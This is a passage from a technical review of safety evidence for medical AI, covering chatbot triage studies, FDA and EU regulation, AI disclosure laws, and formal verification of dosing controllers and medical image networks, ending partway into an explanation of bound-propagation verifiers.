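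The format of the test also affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the model to answer with a single letter from A to D and had not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency cases to six other models. The models underestimated the urgency in 17 per cent of responses with the original format, but in 50 per cent when they answered in their own words. All the free-text errors were advice to seek care the same day, which the scoring scale counted as less than an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not show that it was safe.

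A broader test of psychiatric cases found a lower rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reported that the chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.8 to 15.9 per cent, partly because the same cases were used across the 15 chatbots. Across all levels of urgency, 97 per cent of wrong answers erred towards more urgent care. The chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 missed emergencies, so a system that called for human help only when reported confidence was low would have caught none of them.

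Both studies gave the model all the relevant facts at once, but real patients often leave something out. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on cases that unfold in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5 per cent of the time, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next. They usually recommended some form of care before they knew enough to choose it.

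### What patients achieve with a chatbot

Good medical advice from a language model helps only if the patient supplies the right facts and acts on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, named possible conditions and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while the control group used whatever they liked, mostly internet search.

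| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Sometimes the model's reply included the right condition and the user ignored it. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

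The tests developers usually run did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 per cent of people using it succeeded. Simulated patients scored higher than the real participants, and the two sets of scores were only weakly related.

The three models in that study are now old, and a newer trial of a narrower product is more encouraging. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 American adults, compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of a program that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated all three similarly high for safety, and users of the specialised program more often felt prepared. The trial measured how people felt immediately after the conversation and did not follow their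 health. Preparing questions for a doctor is also safer than deciding whether to see one, because the doctor can correct a mistake.

### One harmful reply in 100,000

If a service holds 10 million medical conversations a day and 99.999 per cent of them are safe, the remaining one in 100,000 would still produce 100 harmful replies a day, or 36,500 a year.

To support that rate by testing, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations without a harmful reply. A clinician who spent five minutes judging each one would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

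The lowest unsafe rate that physicians found in the 2025 test, 5 per cent, is 5,000 times one in 100,000. Testers can find errors this common without any proof. The immediate task for chatbots is therefore to remove common failures. The limits of testing become the main obstacle only after that.

### What the FDA accepts

The FDA regulates software according to its intended purpose, so a program sold for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. American law exempts some decision-support software for clinicians, provided they can review the reasons for a recommendation and don't have to rely on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients. General-purpose chatbots have mostly stayed outside device regulation because their makers don't sell them for medical purposes, even though millions of people use them that way.

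Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers usually support this by reporting performance on data kept out of training, sometimes with a clinical study. The FDA has regulated automatic insulin controllers as a separate class since 2019, and for these it requires clinical data that represent the intended users.

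The agency also lets manufacturers agree on certain future changes in advance, including retraining, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out the tests each new version must pass. Because retraining invalidates an earlier proof, a manufacturer could include a verifier run among those tests.

Generative AI fits this system less well, because one chatbot can answer an unlimited range of questions. The FDA asked outside advisers about generative devices in November 2024 and about mental health chatbots in November 2025. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

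### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's medical device regulation classifies devices by risk. It puts closed-loop systems that largely determine a patient's treatment in class III, the highest. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or above, so a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess it. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation, manage the risks, validate the software and monitor the product after release.

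The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including most medical AI that a notified body must assess. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Developers must make systems resilient to errors and, where appropriate, protect them against adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical threshold. Both a proof of local robustness and a good set of tests would be relevant evidence.

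These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. The lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late technical standards, which are supposed to define what "appropriate" means in practice for manufacturers. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

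Medical devices could still leave this regime. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would revise device law and move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most duties apply to products only through their own sector's law. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposed the change and asked for stable legislation with more guidance. The July amendment moved machinery there but not medical devices.

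None of these American or European rules requires a mathematical proof. A manufacturer may submit one to support an application, but it would not replace the clinical evidence.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Descriptions of the law differ on whether a chatbot must always disclose that it is an AI or only when a user asks. The answer depends on the jurisdiction.

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction, whether or not they ask, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the July amendment did not postpone it. The amendment did give existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50's separate requirement for machine-readable marks on AI-generated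 content.

Utah generally requires businesses to disclose their use of AI only when a customer clearly asks. Medicine and other licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires disclosure before first use, again after a week without use, and whenever the user asks.

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, go further. Since November 2025, New York has required a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Since January 2026, California has required such a notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, with a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

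Some states restrict what AI may do in healthcare. In 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. California bars AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence, and requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

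These state laws don't require proof either, and a developer can comply with many of them without it. A fixed banner and a timer are ordinary software, which engineers can check without analysing the neural network. A duty to answer truthfully when asked is harder, because people can phrase the question in countless ways and the system has to recognise all of them. safeNLP, a benchmark for verifiers, includes this problem.

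### Proof or clinical evidence

Researchers in verification tend to think that this leaves a gap. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications, though their examples are fields such as robotics and cybersecurity, not medicine. In medicine, the argument is that few developers can recruit 100,000 patients to look for a rare harm, and monitoring after release can find it only once it has hurt someone. Monitoring also depends on somebody connecting the harm to the product, and a person who followed bad advice at home and got sicker may never report it. A proof would be available before any patient used the product.

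Clinical researchers usually ask for better studies. Bean and colleagues want developers to test health chatbots with real users before release. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest safety checks before sale, like those for medical devices. In *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field lacks validation that follows patients forward in time and measures their outcomes.

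There are good reasons not to require a proof for every medical AI. A proof concerns the network's output, but many of the failures in Bean and colleagues' study arose in the interaction between the model and its user. A proof also needs a definition of the right answer, and doctors often disagree about it. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians chose the same level of urgency for a case only 63 per cent of the time. Requiring a proof would also exclude all language models, including narrow products that may help people.

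The case for requiring proof is much stronger for closed-loop dosing, where clinicians can state some of the limits as numbers. A manufacturer would still need a trial to show that the doses control glucose well, because a pump that never gave insulin would satisfy every limit on overdosing. For image triage and decision support, trials are more useful evidence than proof, which can remain optional.

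For chatbots, a requirement could sensibly cover particular safeguards. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on a case in which a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of the case, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results. A trial that measured average health outcomes would be unlikely to reveal this fault. A requirement that normal test results never switch off the banner is a natural candidate for proof because it applies to a whole set of messages.

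## Writing a property that can be proved: drug dosing and medical images

Clinicians state safety requirements in terms of the patient, but a verifier can only check a property of a network's inputs and outputs. "The drug must never reach a toxic level" describes the drug level in a patient's body over days or weeks. A dosing network turns a few measurements into one dose and does not model what happens afterwards. Before anyone runs a verifier, somebody has to find a condition on the single dose and prove that meeting it keeps the patient safe.

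### From a toxic limit to a single dose

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) wrote a property that can be proved for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. They cite a clinical study in which the drug harmed the kidneys of 31.7 per cent of patients. They require that the concentration of vancomycin in the blood never exceed a toxic limit L, however many doses the patient receives.

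To connect doses with concentrations, they use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed container. The drug enters from the gut at a speed set by an absorption constant kₐ. It leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration, set by an elimination constant kₑ. The volume V is the amount of fluid in which the drug appears to be dissolved, which is usually much more than the volume of blood because the drug spreads into other tissues. At time t after a dose D, the concentration due to that dose is

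C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The concentration rises while the gut absorbs the drug, peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. When the patient takes several doses, the model adds up their contributions. Sirman and colleagues describe this sum as an overestimate, because the body clears more drug when the concentration is higher. The formula already accounts for that, however, so within the model the sum is exact and provides no extra safety margin.

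Now suppose the concentration is c when the next dose is due. If the earlier doses have all passed their peaks, the drug already in the blood can only decline. The concentration therefore cannot rise above c plus the peak of the new dose, which gives a condition on the network:

*for every c from 0 to L, c + the new dose's peak ≤ L.*

Once kₐ, kₑ and V are fixed, the peak is the dose multiplied by a constant. The condition is then linear, with no exponentials or time variable, so a verifier can handle it.

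### A worked dose

The constants in this example are illustrative and are not a guide to treatment. Take an absorption constant of 1.0 per hour, an elimination constant of 0.1 per hour, a volume of 50 litres and a limit of 20 mg/L. A dose then peaks after ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.6 hours. The peak for each milligram is

1 / (50 × 0.9) × (0.774 − 0.077) ≈ 0.0155 mg/L.

If the current concentration is 12 mg/L, the dose can add at most 8 mg/L, so the largest dose that meets the condition is 8 / 0.0155, or about 516 mg. A network that recommends 400 mg at this point passes, but one that recommends 600 mg fails because that dose would add 9.3 mg/L and bring the concentration to 21.3 mg/L, above the limit of 20 mg/L.

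The condition is stricter than the requirement because it includes the full 12 mg/L in the new peak, although the body has removed some of it by then. In the model, a dose of 517 mg raises the concentration to only about 17.7 mg/L. Ignoring this removal makes the property simpler to check, but it rules out some larger doses that would also be safe.

### The proof for any number of doses

Sirman and colleagues used Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, to prove that the condition is sufficient. People write a proof in Rocq's language, and the program checks every step. Their proof is by induction. It establishes the result for one dose, then shows that if any number of doses has stayed within the limit, one more will too.

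The second part of the argument starts when a new dose is due. The theorem requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak, so the concentration from every earlier dose is now declining. The total from those doses is at most L by assumption, so it lies in the range where the network meets the condition. The new dose therefore keeps the concentration within the limit until the next one is due. The same argument then applies to the next dose, so checking one dose is enough for a treatment of any length.

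The theorem allows a patient to start treatment with some drug already in the blood, but it doesn't fully account for that drug. The network uses the initial amount to choose the first dose, but the total that the theorem keeps below L includes only the doses that the controller gives. As a result, the concentration that the network receives at every later dose also omits the initial amount.

With the constants above, a patient who starts at 12 mg/L and receives 517 mg still has about 3.5 mg/L from that dose twelve hours later, so the condition permits another 1,068 mg. The theorem's total stays below 20 mg/L. But almost 3 mg/L of the drug present before the first dose is still in the blood at the next peak, and the true concentration reaches about 22 mg/L.

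A controller that measured the patient's blood before each dose would avoid the error, because the measurement would include all the drug. The theorem also looks easy to repair. If the original drug has been fully absorbed, it can be added to the total as a term that only declines, and the same induction works.

### The check on the network

The network calculates a dose from drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU nodes. Sirman and colleagues wrote the property in Vehicle, a language that translates one specification into questions for a verifier and a matching statement for Rocq. This reduces the risk that the verifier and Rocq work on slightly different properties.

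The verifier is Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that treats the network as a set of constraints and searches for an input that violates the property. The property covers concentrations from 0 to L, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Vehicle converts these ranges to the rescaled numbers on which the network was trained, so the author can write them in clinical units and a doctor can read the specification and object to it.

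The translation still required some compromises. Vehicle cannot represent the exponentials exactly, so the specification uses rounded values. Rocq must then confirm that the rounding is safe, meaning that it makes the predicted peak too high, never too low. The paper's explanation gives the wrong direction for the rounding, but the specification is correct.

Marabou also could not handle the strict inequalities that arise when it searches for violations of "at most L". Sirman and colleagues changed the property to "less than L" and split it in two. For patients at up to 99 per cent of the limit, the network must meet this stricter condition. In the last 1 per cent, it must recommend less than some tiny dose ε, which the proof treats as zero. The network always recommends slightly more than zero, so a real pump would have to round doses below ε down to zero to avoid giving more drug to a patient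 already at the limit.

### What the proof leaves out

A controller that never treats anyone would satisfy the safety requirement, just like the insulin pump that never gives a dose. Sirman and colleagues built their network to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A second property could require treatment, for example a dose of at least 250 mg whenever the concentration is below 5 mg/L and the temperature is above 38.5 °C. Marabou could check this property too, because it is also linear.

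The training data came from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, with doses chosen by a simple rule, so there is no evidence about whether the network benefits real patients. This does not affect the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on how the network got its weights.

The most serious mismatch is that the model assumes patients swallow vancomycin. The gut absorbs very little of the drug, so doctors give it by mouth mainly for bowel infections and treat severe infections elsewhere by infusing it into a vein. An infusion delivers the drug to the blood much faster, so the peak concentration is higher. In the worked example, infusing the "safe" 517 mg over one hour would raise the concentration from 12 to about 20.7 mg/L, which is above the limit. Researchers could adapt the method by replacing the formula for the peak, but the existing proof doesn't apply to the patients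 who motivated it.

The proof also treats each patient's constants as exact. Marabou checks one set of constants at a time, so a patient with different constants needs a new check. Each check covers weights from 50 to 100 kg but keeps the volume V fixed, because a volume that depended on weight would make the property non-linear. In the worked example, if the patient's true volume is 35 litres instead of 50, a dose of 517 mg raises the concentration to about 21 mg/L.

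Engineers can write some of this uncertainty into the property. If a blood test may be wrong by up to 1 mg/L, the condition can assume that the true concentration is 1 mg/L higher than the reading. The largest permitted dose at a reading of 12 mg/L then falls from 517 to 452 mg. The condition can also assume the smallest plausible value for the volume. Each allowance makes the guarantee more realistic but lowers the largest permitted dose.

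The proof also holds only for inputs within set ranges. The simulation forces temperature and white cell count to stay within them, but a real patient's fever can rise to 40.5 °C, which is out of range. The proof then no longer covers the network's next dose, even if the concentration is still safe.

Rocq did not check Marabou's work either. It accepted the result for the network as an axiom, a statement taken as true without proof. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore make the argument invalid without Rocq detecting it. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that Vehicle will eventually produce evidence that a proof assistant can check.

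Finally, the limit may be the wrong measure of harm. Since 2020, American guidelines have recommended judging vancomycin doses mainly by total exposure over 24 hours, which is the average concentration multiplied by 24 hours. A patient who peaks at 25 mg/L twice a day, with the drug declining at the rate in the example, violates the property with an exposure of about 350 mg·h/L, while a patient held at 19 mg/L all day satisfies it with a higher exposure of 456 mg·h/L.

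### Following a system through time

Most closed-loop verifiers, which analyse a network together with the system it controls, instead start with a set of possible states, calculate every output the network could give, and work out the set of states that could follow. They repeat this for each decision in the period under study.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the verifier encloses each one in a simpler shape that is slightly too large. Each step starts from the enlarged shape left by the last, so the errors can accumulate. If every step made the set 5 per cent too wide, for example, it would be seven times its true width after 40 steps and more than a million times its true width after 288 steps, which is one day of insulin control with a decision every five minutes. The errors accumulate less in systems that naturally settle down, but the verifier may still be unable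 to rule out states that never occur.

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for such tools, shows what they can currently handle. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 problems involving vehicles, aircraft, robots and pendulums, none of them medical. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025.

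One unsolved problem concerned a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set that the tool CORA computed "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, produced a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved. In another problem, a cart balances a pole, and the controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA proved the property for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as the original, and no other tool proved it at all.

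The way a developer trains a controller can greatly affect how long verification takes. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's state.

Vancomycert avoids the accumulation of errors because its condition on one dose covers all future doses. Sirman and colleagues say the closest earlier work is VerSAILLE, a method demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance. VerSAILLE derives a property for the network from a set of control actions already proved safe. Both methods give guarantees with no time limit, but they need a person to find a suitable condition, and some systems may not have one that a verifier can check. Vancomycin is a favourable case because its concentration falls whenever the controller does nothing.

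### Insulin

Insulin is harder to handle this way because the patient's safety depends on glucose, which a dose affects only indirectly and after a delay. Several doses that are each reasonable can combine to cause hypoglycaemia hours later. Meals raise glucose, exercise can lower it, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh and Basu (2026) designed a control method that keeps glucose within a prescribed range without needing an accurate model of each patient. The safety comes from the design of the method, so there is no trained network to verify afterwards. They derived conditions under which the guarantee holds, given limits on meal size and on errors in the controller's estimates, so it doesn't cover a patient who eats a larger meal than the limit allows.

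*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another safeguard, a "shield" around a learned insulin controller. The shield takes the doses that the controller ranks highest and predicts the patient's glucose over a fixed period for each dose with a range of meal sizes. It penalises a dose if the predicted glucose falls close to 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) or rises close to 180 mg/dL (10 mmol/L).

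The paper calls this predictive safety verification, but the predictions come from a learned model that can be wrong. The shield's thresholds leave a margin for error, but it is enough only if the model's errors are smaller. The shield may well make the controller safer, but it does not provide a certificate.

### Why robustness stands in for diagnosis

A drug limit is a number, but nobody can write "this scan shows a tumour" as a formula over pixels. If such a formula existed, there would be little need for a neural network. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Gupta (2019) says an image classifier should ideally give the right answer for "every real-life image" in each category, and for every small change to each image. As with the images of a car cutting in, there is no formula for the set of real-life images in a category.

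Gupta proposed describing the set of images with a generative model, a second network that produces images. A proof would then cover the images the second network can produce, which may not include those of an unusual patient.

Researchers usually verify local robustness instead, around one scan that the model classifies correctly. This property concerns the stability of the model's answer rather than its medical accuracy, so a model that calls every scan healthy is perfectly robust. A hospital could also run the verifier on each new patient's scan, but a proof would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

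### Which changes to allow

The usual definition of local robustness lets every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount. This is convenient for verifiers, but scanners tend to affect many pixels together. The tutorial *Medical Imaging*, from the verification research group VeriVITAL, shows how to describe several of these effects. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the receiver's uneven sensitivity multiplies brightness by a factor that varies smoothly across the image. A different display setting raises each pixel's brightness to a power called gamma.

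The tutorial converts these effects into a lowest and highest value for each pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and gamma between 0.9 and 1.1, a pixel of 0.5 may take any value from about 0.47 to 0.54. The resulting set contains every image that gamma changes in this range can produce, so a proof holds for all of them. But it also contains images in which one pixel has been darkened and an equally bright neighbour lightened, which no gamma change could produce. A counterexample may therefore be an image that no patient's scan would resemble.

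Adding a layer in front of the network can keep the pixels linked. For a uniform change in brightness, the new layer has a single input, the size of the change, and adds it to every pixel. The verifier then searches over one number instead of hundreds. One problem in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) used the same idea for smooth variations in brightness, with small photographs rather than medical scans. The extra layer reduced that problem to 16 inputs.

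In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Aghdam compared independent noise with uniform brightness shifts on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, all only 28 by 28 pixels. They used two types of network, one with two hidden layers of 128 nodes and the other a small convolutional network, a common design for images. The models classified 83 per cent of the chest images and about 70 per cent of the skin images correctly.

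DiSanto and Aghdam put 320 robustness questions to two verifiers, using only images that the models had classified correctly.

| | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 200 | 49 | 71 |
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 111 | 3 |

The verifiers never contradicted each other. α,β-CROWN, which works mainly by bound propagation, found counterexamples for 62 of the questions that Marabou left undecided within its two-minute limit. (The overall totals given elsewhere in the manuscript differ slightly from these.)

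DiSanto and Aghdam concluded that brightness shifts expose worse failures than noise, but they mostly tested shifts of 5 or 10 grey levels out of 255, compared with 1 to 5 levels for noise. If noise can change each pixel independently by up to 5 levels, it can also shift them all by 5 together, so a model that is robust to that noise must be robust to that shift. The experiment does show that these small models often fail under modest changes in brightness, which a different exposure could cause.

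### Segmentation

Many medical networks do more than classify a scan. A segmentation network labels each pixel, or each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) in a 3D scan, for example to outline an organ before radiotherapy. The property to be proved for such a network has to cover thousands of labels at once.

In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) analysed a network that outlines kidneys. They trained it on 30 cases and reduced the scans to 32 voxels in each direction. That still left 32,768 voxels to label and about 460,000 ReLU operations.

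They measured fragility, which they defined as the number of voxels whose label can change divided by the number of kidney voxels. They tested three scans with three kinds of change. Darkening dimmed the brightest voxels by up to 1.5 per cent. Beam hardening, an effect of X-rays passing through tissue, darkened the centre of the image. The third altered a small patch.

| Change | Analyses finished | Time when finished | Fragility |
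|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening | 22 of 23 | 44 minutes to 35 hours | 0 to 0.25 |
| Beam hardening | 3 of 6 | 15 to 84 hours | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Altered patch | 6 of 9 | 45 minutes to 159 hours | 0.006 to 0.28 |

The other seven analyses ran for more than a week or used up the computer's 256 GB of memory. Beam hardening could be analysed when the drop in brightness at the centre was between 50 and 51 grey levels, but all three analyses ran out of memory when the range was 50 to 150 levels and covered more layers of the scan.

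These results can reveal weaknesses, but the network is far from one that a hospital would use. At this resolution, the kidneys in the test scans occupied fewer than 200 voxels. Stuart and Duggirala want to analyse scans with 512 voxels in each direction, or 4,096 times as many in total. They estimate that their method would need to become at least a thousand times more efficient for this.

They also described their work as the first robustness verification for medical imaging. Johnson (2024) had already claimed the first formal verification of medical image segmentation, for a network that finds multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans.

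Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *NNV3* that exact verification currently fails on high-dimensional problems such as larger segmentation networks, so their tool offers statistical certificates for networks that outline lungs in X-rays. The method builds on *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), who tested their approach on lung X-rays and images of blood vessels in the retina. It classifies each pixel as robust, not robust or unknown, but a small share of altered images may still break the result.

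Medical imaging now uses even larger models. Muneer and colleagues describe MedSAM, a segmentation model trained on more than a million annotated images from several kinds of scanner. NNV3 does not yet support attention, a component that such models depend on.

### Worst cases and ordinary variation

Some researchers think worst-case robustness is the wrong goal for medical images. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that the probability of a wrong answer under realistic variation is more useful in practice. Hospital scans usually vary because of equipment and patients, not because an attacker has chosen the worst possible noise. A model could fail the worst-case test because of one pattern that no scanner would produce.

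This argument is reasonable for everyday image quality. However, unlike a worst-case proof, the probability depends on an assumed mix of variations, and the actual mix changes when a hospital buys a new scanner.

Neither approach covers the larger differences between hospitals. Stuart and Duggirala cite a pneumonia detector that performed significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital other than the one where it was trained. Muneer and colleagues report that the accuracy of newer models also often falls sharply on outside data. Hospitals can differ in their patients, their equipment and how staff process images. A verified set of small pixel changes around a scan is unlikely to include all these differences.

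### Testing a property before proving it

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes, so it helps to look for flaws in the property before spending days on verification. One simple test is to check whether a useless model satisfies it. If a controller that never treats the patient passes, a second property is needed to require treatment.

The companion property must not contradict the original one. Suppose a clinician asks for at least 500 mg whenever the patient's temperature is above 38.5 °C. In the worked example, the safety condition allows only about 65 mg at a concentration of 19 mg/L, so no network can satisfy both properties, however it is trained. The clinician has to decide which requirement to relax, for instance by applying the 500 mg minimum only at low concentrations.

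Engineers can also simulate a few cases that the property is supposed to rule out. Simulating one patient who starts with drug in the blood is enough to reveal the gap in the vancomycin theorem, and simulating an infusion shows that the formula for the peak depends on the route of administration. These tests take little effort and can reveal mistakes in the property itself, which a verifier cannot find because it only checks whether the model satisfies the property.

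For images, the nearest equivalent of a treatment requirement is accuracy on scans that experts have labelled. Certified accuracy is the share of these test scans that the model classifies correctly and for which its robustness has been proved. A model that calls every scan healthy gets no credit for the diseased ones, but it still scores 90 per cent if 90 per cent of the test scans are healthy. An assessor should therefore ask for the certified accuracy for each disease separately.

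## How a verifier proves a property

A verifier must check a claim about infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of arithmetic. The leading tools calculate limits that the output cannot exceed and compare those limits with the property. A network with a single ReLU node is enough to show how this works and how it can fail.

### One neuron

Take the network

y = 2·ReLU(x) − x, for x between −1 and 1,

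and the property y ≥ −0.5. For positive x the output is 2x − x = x, and for negative x it is −x, so y is the absolute value of x. Its smallest value is 0 and the property is true. Nobody can simplify a real network by hand like this, so a verifier needs a method that works mechanically.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lowest and a highest value. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, 2·ReLU(x) between 0 and 2, and −x between −1 and 1. Adding the lowest values and then the highest values gives limits of −1 and 3 for y. These limits are correct, but −1 is below −0.5, so they don't prove the property. No input can produce the lower limit, because it combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with −x = −1, which requires x = 1.

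Keeping x in the formula avoids this mistake. For any slope a from 0 to 1, the line a·x never rises above ReLU(x), so

y ≥ 2ax − x = (2a − 1)x.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −|2a − 1|. With a = 0 or a = 1, the lower limit is −1, no better than before. With a = 0.5, the lower limit is 0, which proves the property. Any slope from 0.25 to 0.75 would also prove it.

The verifier can also split the problem at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) = x, so y = x. When x < 0, ReLU(x) = 0, so y = −x. Neither case needs an approximation, so the lower limit of 0 is exact.

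### Interval bounds

The same steps apply to a network of any size. Suppose a node computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then

lowest z = Σ max(wᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + Σ min(wᵢ, 0)·uᵢ + b.

Swapping l and u gives the highest z. The ReLU turns any negative limit into zero, and the results become the input ranges for the next layer. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP), and it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

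It is enough for some properties. For example, the earlier proof that the invented dosing model gives no insulin when glucose is between 2 and 3.9 used nothing else.

Suppose the clinician extends the glucose range to 10, with active insulin still between 0 and 5 units, and asks that the dose never exceed 5 units. The property is true, since the largest dose is 4 units. The first node's sum, s = 10g − 20a − 39, ranges from −119 to 61, and the second node's sum is s − 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 61 units because it allows the first node to output 61 while the second outputs 0. In reality, the two outputs rise together and almost cancel.

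### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies the sloping line from the one-neuron example to whole networks. The verifier starts with the lowest value l and highest value u of each ReLU node's sum z, and bounds the node's output between two lines.

| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | αz, with α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

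A node in the first two rows is stable, meaning it stays in one mode for every input in X, so its lines are exact. A node in the last row is unstable, because some inputs switch it on and others switch it off. In a ReLU network, all the approximation error comes from unstable nodes.

The verifier then works backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU nodes. For a lower limit, it substitutes the lower line wherever the weight is positive and the upper line wherever the weight is negative. It replaces each z with its formula in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left:

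f(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c, for every x in X.

The right-hand side is smallest when each xᵢ is at the bottom of its range if aᵢ is positive and at the top if aᵢ is negative, so finding the minimum takes no search. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that these limits are much tighter than interval bounds because the backward pass preserves the linear relationships between nodes. The backward pass also takes more computation. The simplest and tightest way to get l and u for a hidden node is to treat that node as the output and run the whole procedure on the layers before it.

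Some tools, including CORA and the French tool PyRAT, use zonotopes instead. A zonotope writes each value as a central number plus multiples of error terms that can vary between −1 and 1. Several nodes can share an error term, so the zonotope records how their values vary together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for inputs between 0 and 1. The first node is stable, but the second is unstable and needs a new error term. The paper calculates an output range of 0 to 3, but the true range is 0 to 2. The new term is twice as large as it has to be, and with the smaller term the upper limit would be 2.5.

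### Optimised slopes

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower line, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best limit. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that developers use to train networks. Their method, α-CROWN, can stop at any moment without losing soundness, because a half-optimised slope is still valid.

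A large network has thousands of slopes to tune. Xu and colleagues also optimised the slopes used to calculate the hidden nodes' ranges. Narrower ranges bring the upper and lower lines closer together, so the method's limits could be better than those of linear programming, an older and slower technique that takes the ranges as fixed.

In the dosing model, the best slope for the second node is about 0.36. It reduces the upper limit from 61 units to 40.7, which is still far too high. No other slope can lower it further, because at s = 1 the first node's upper line allows 40.7, although the node outputs only 1.

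### Branch and bound

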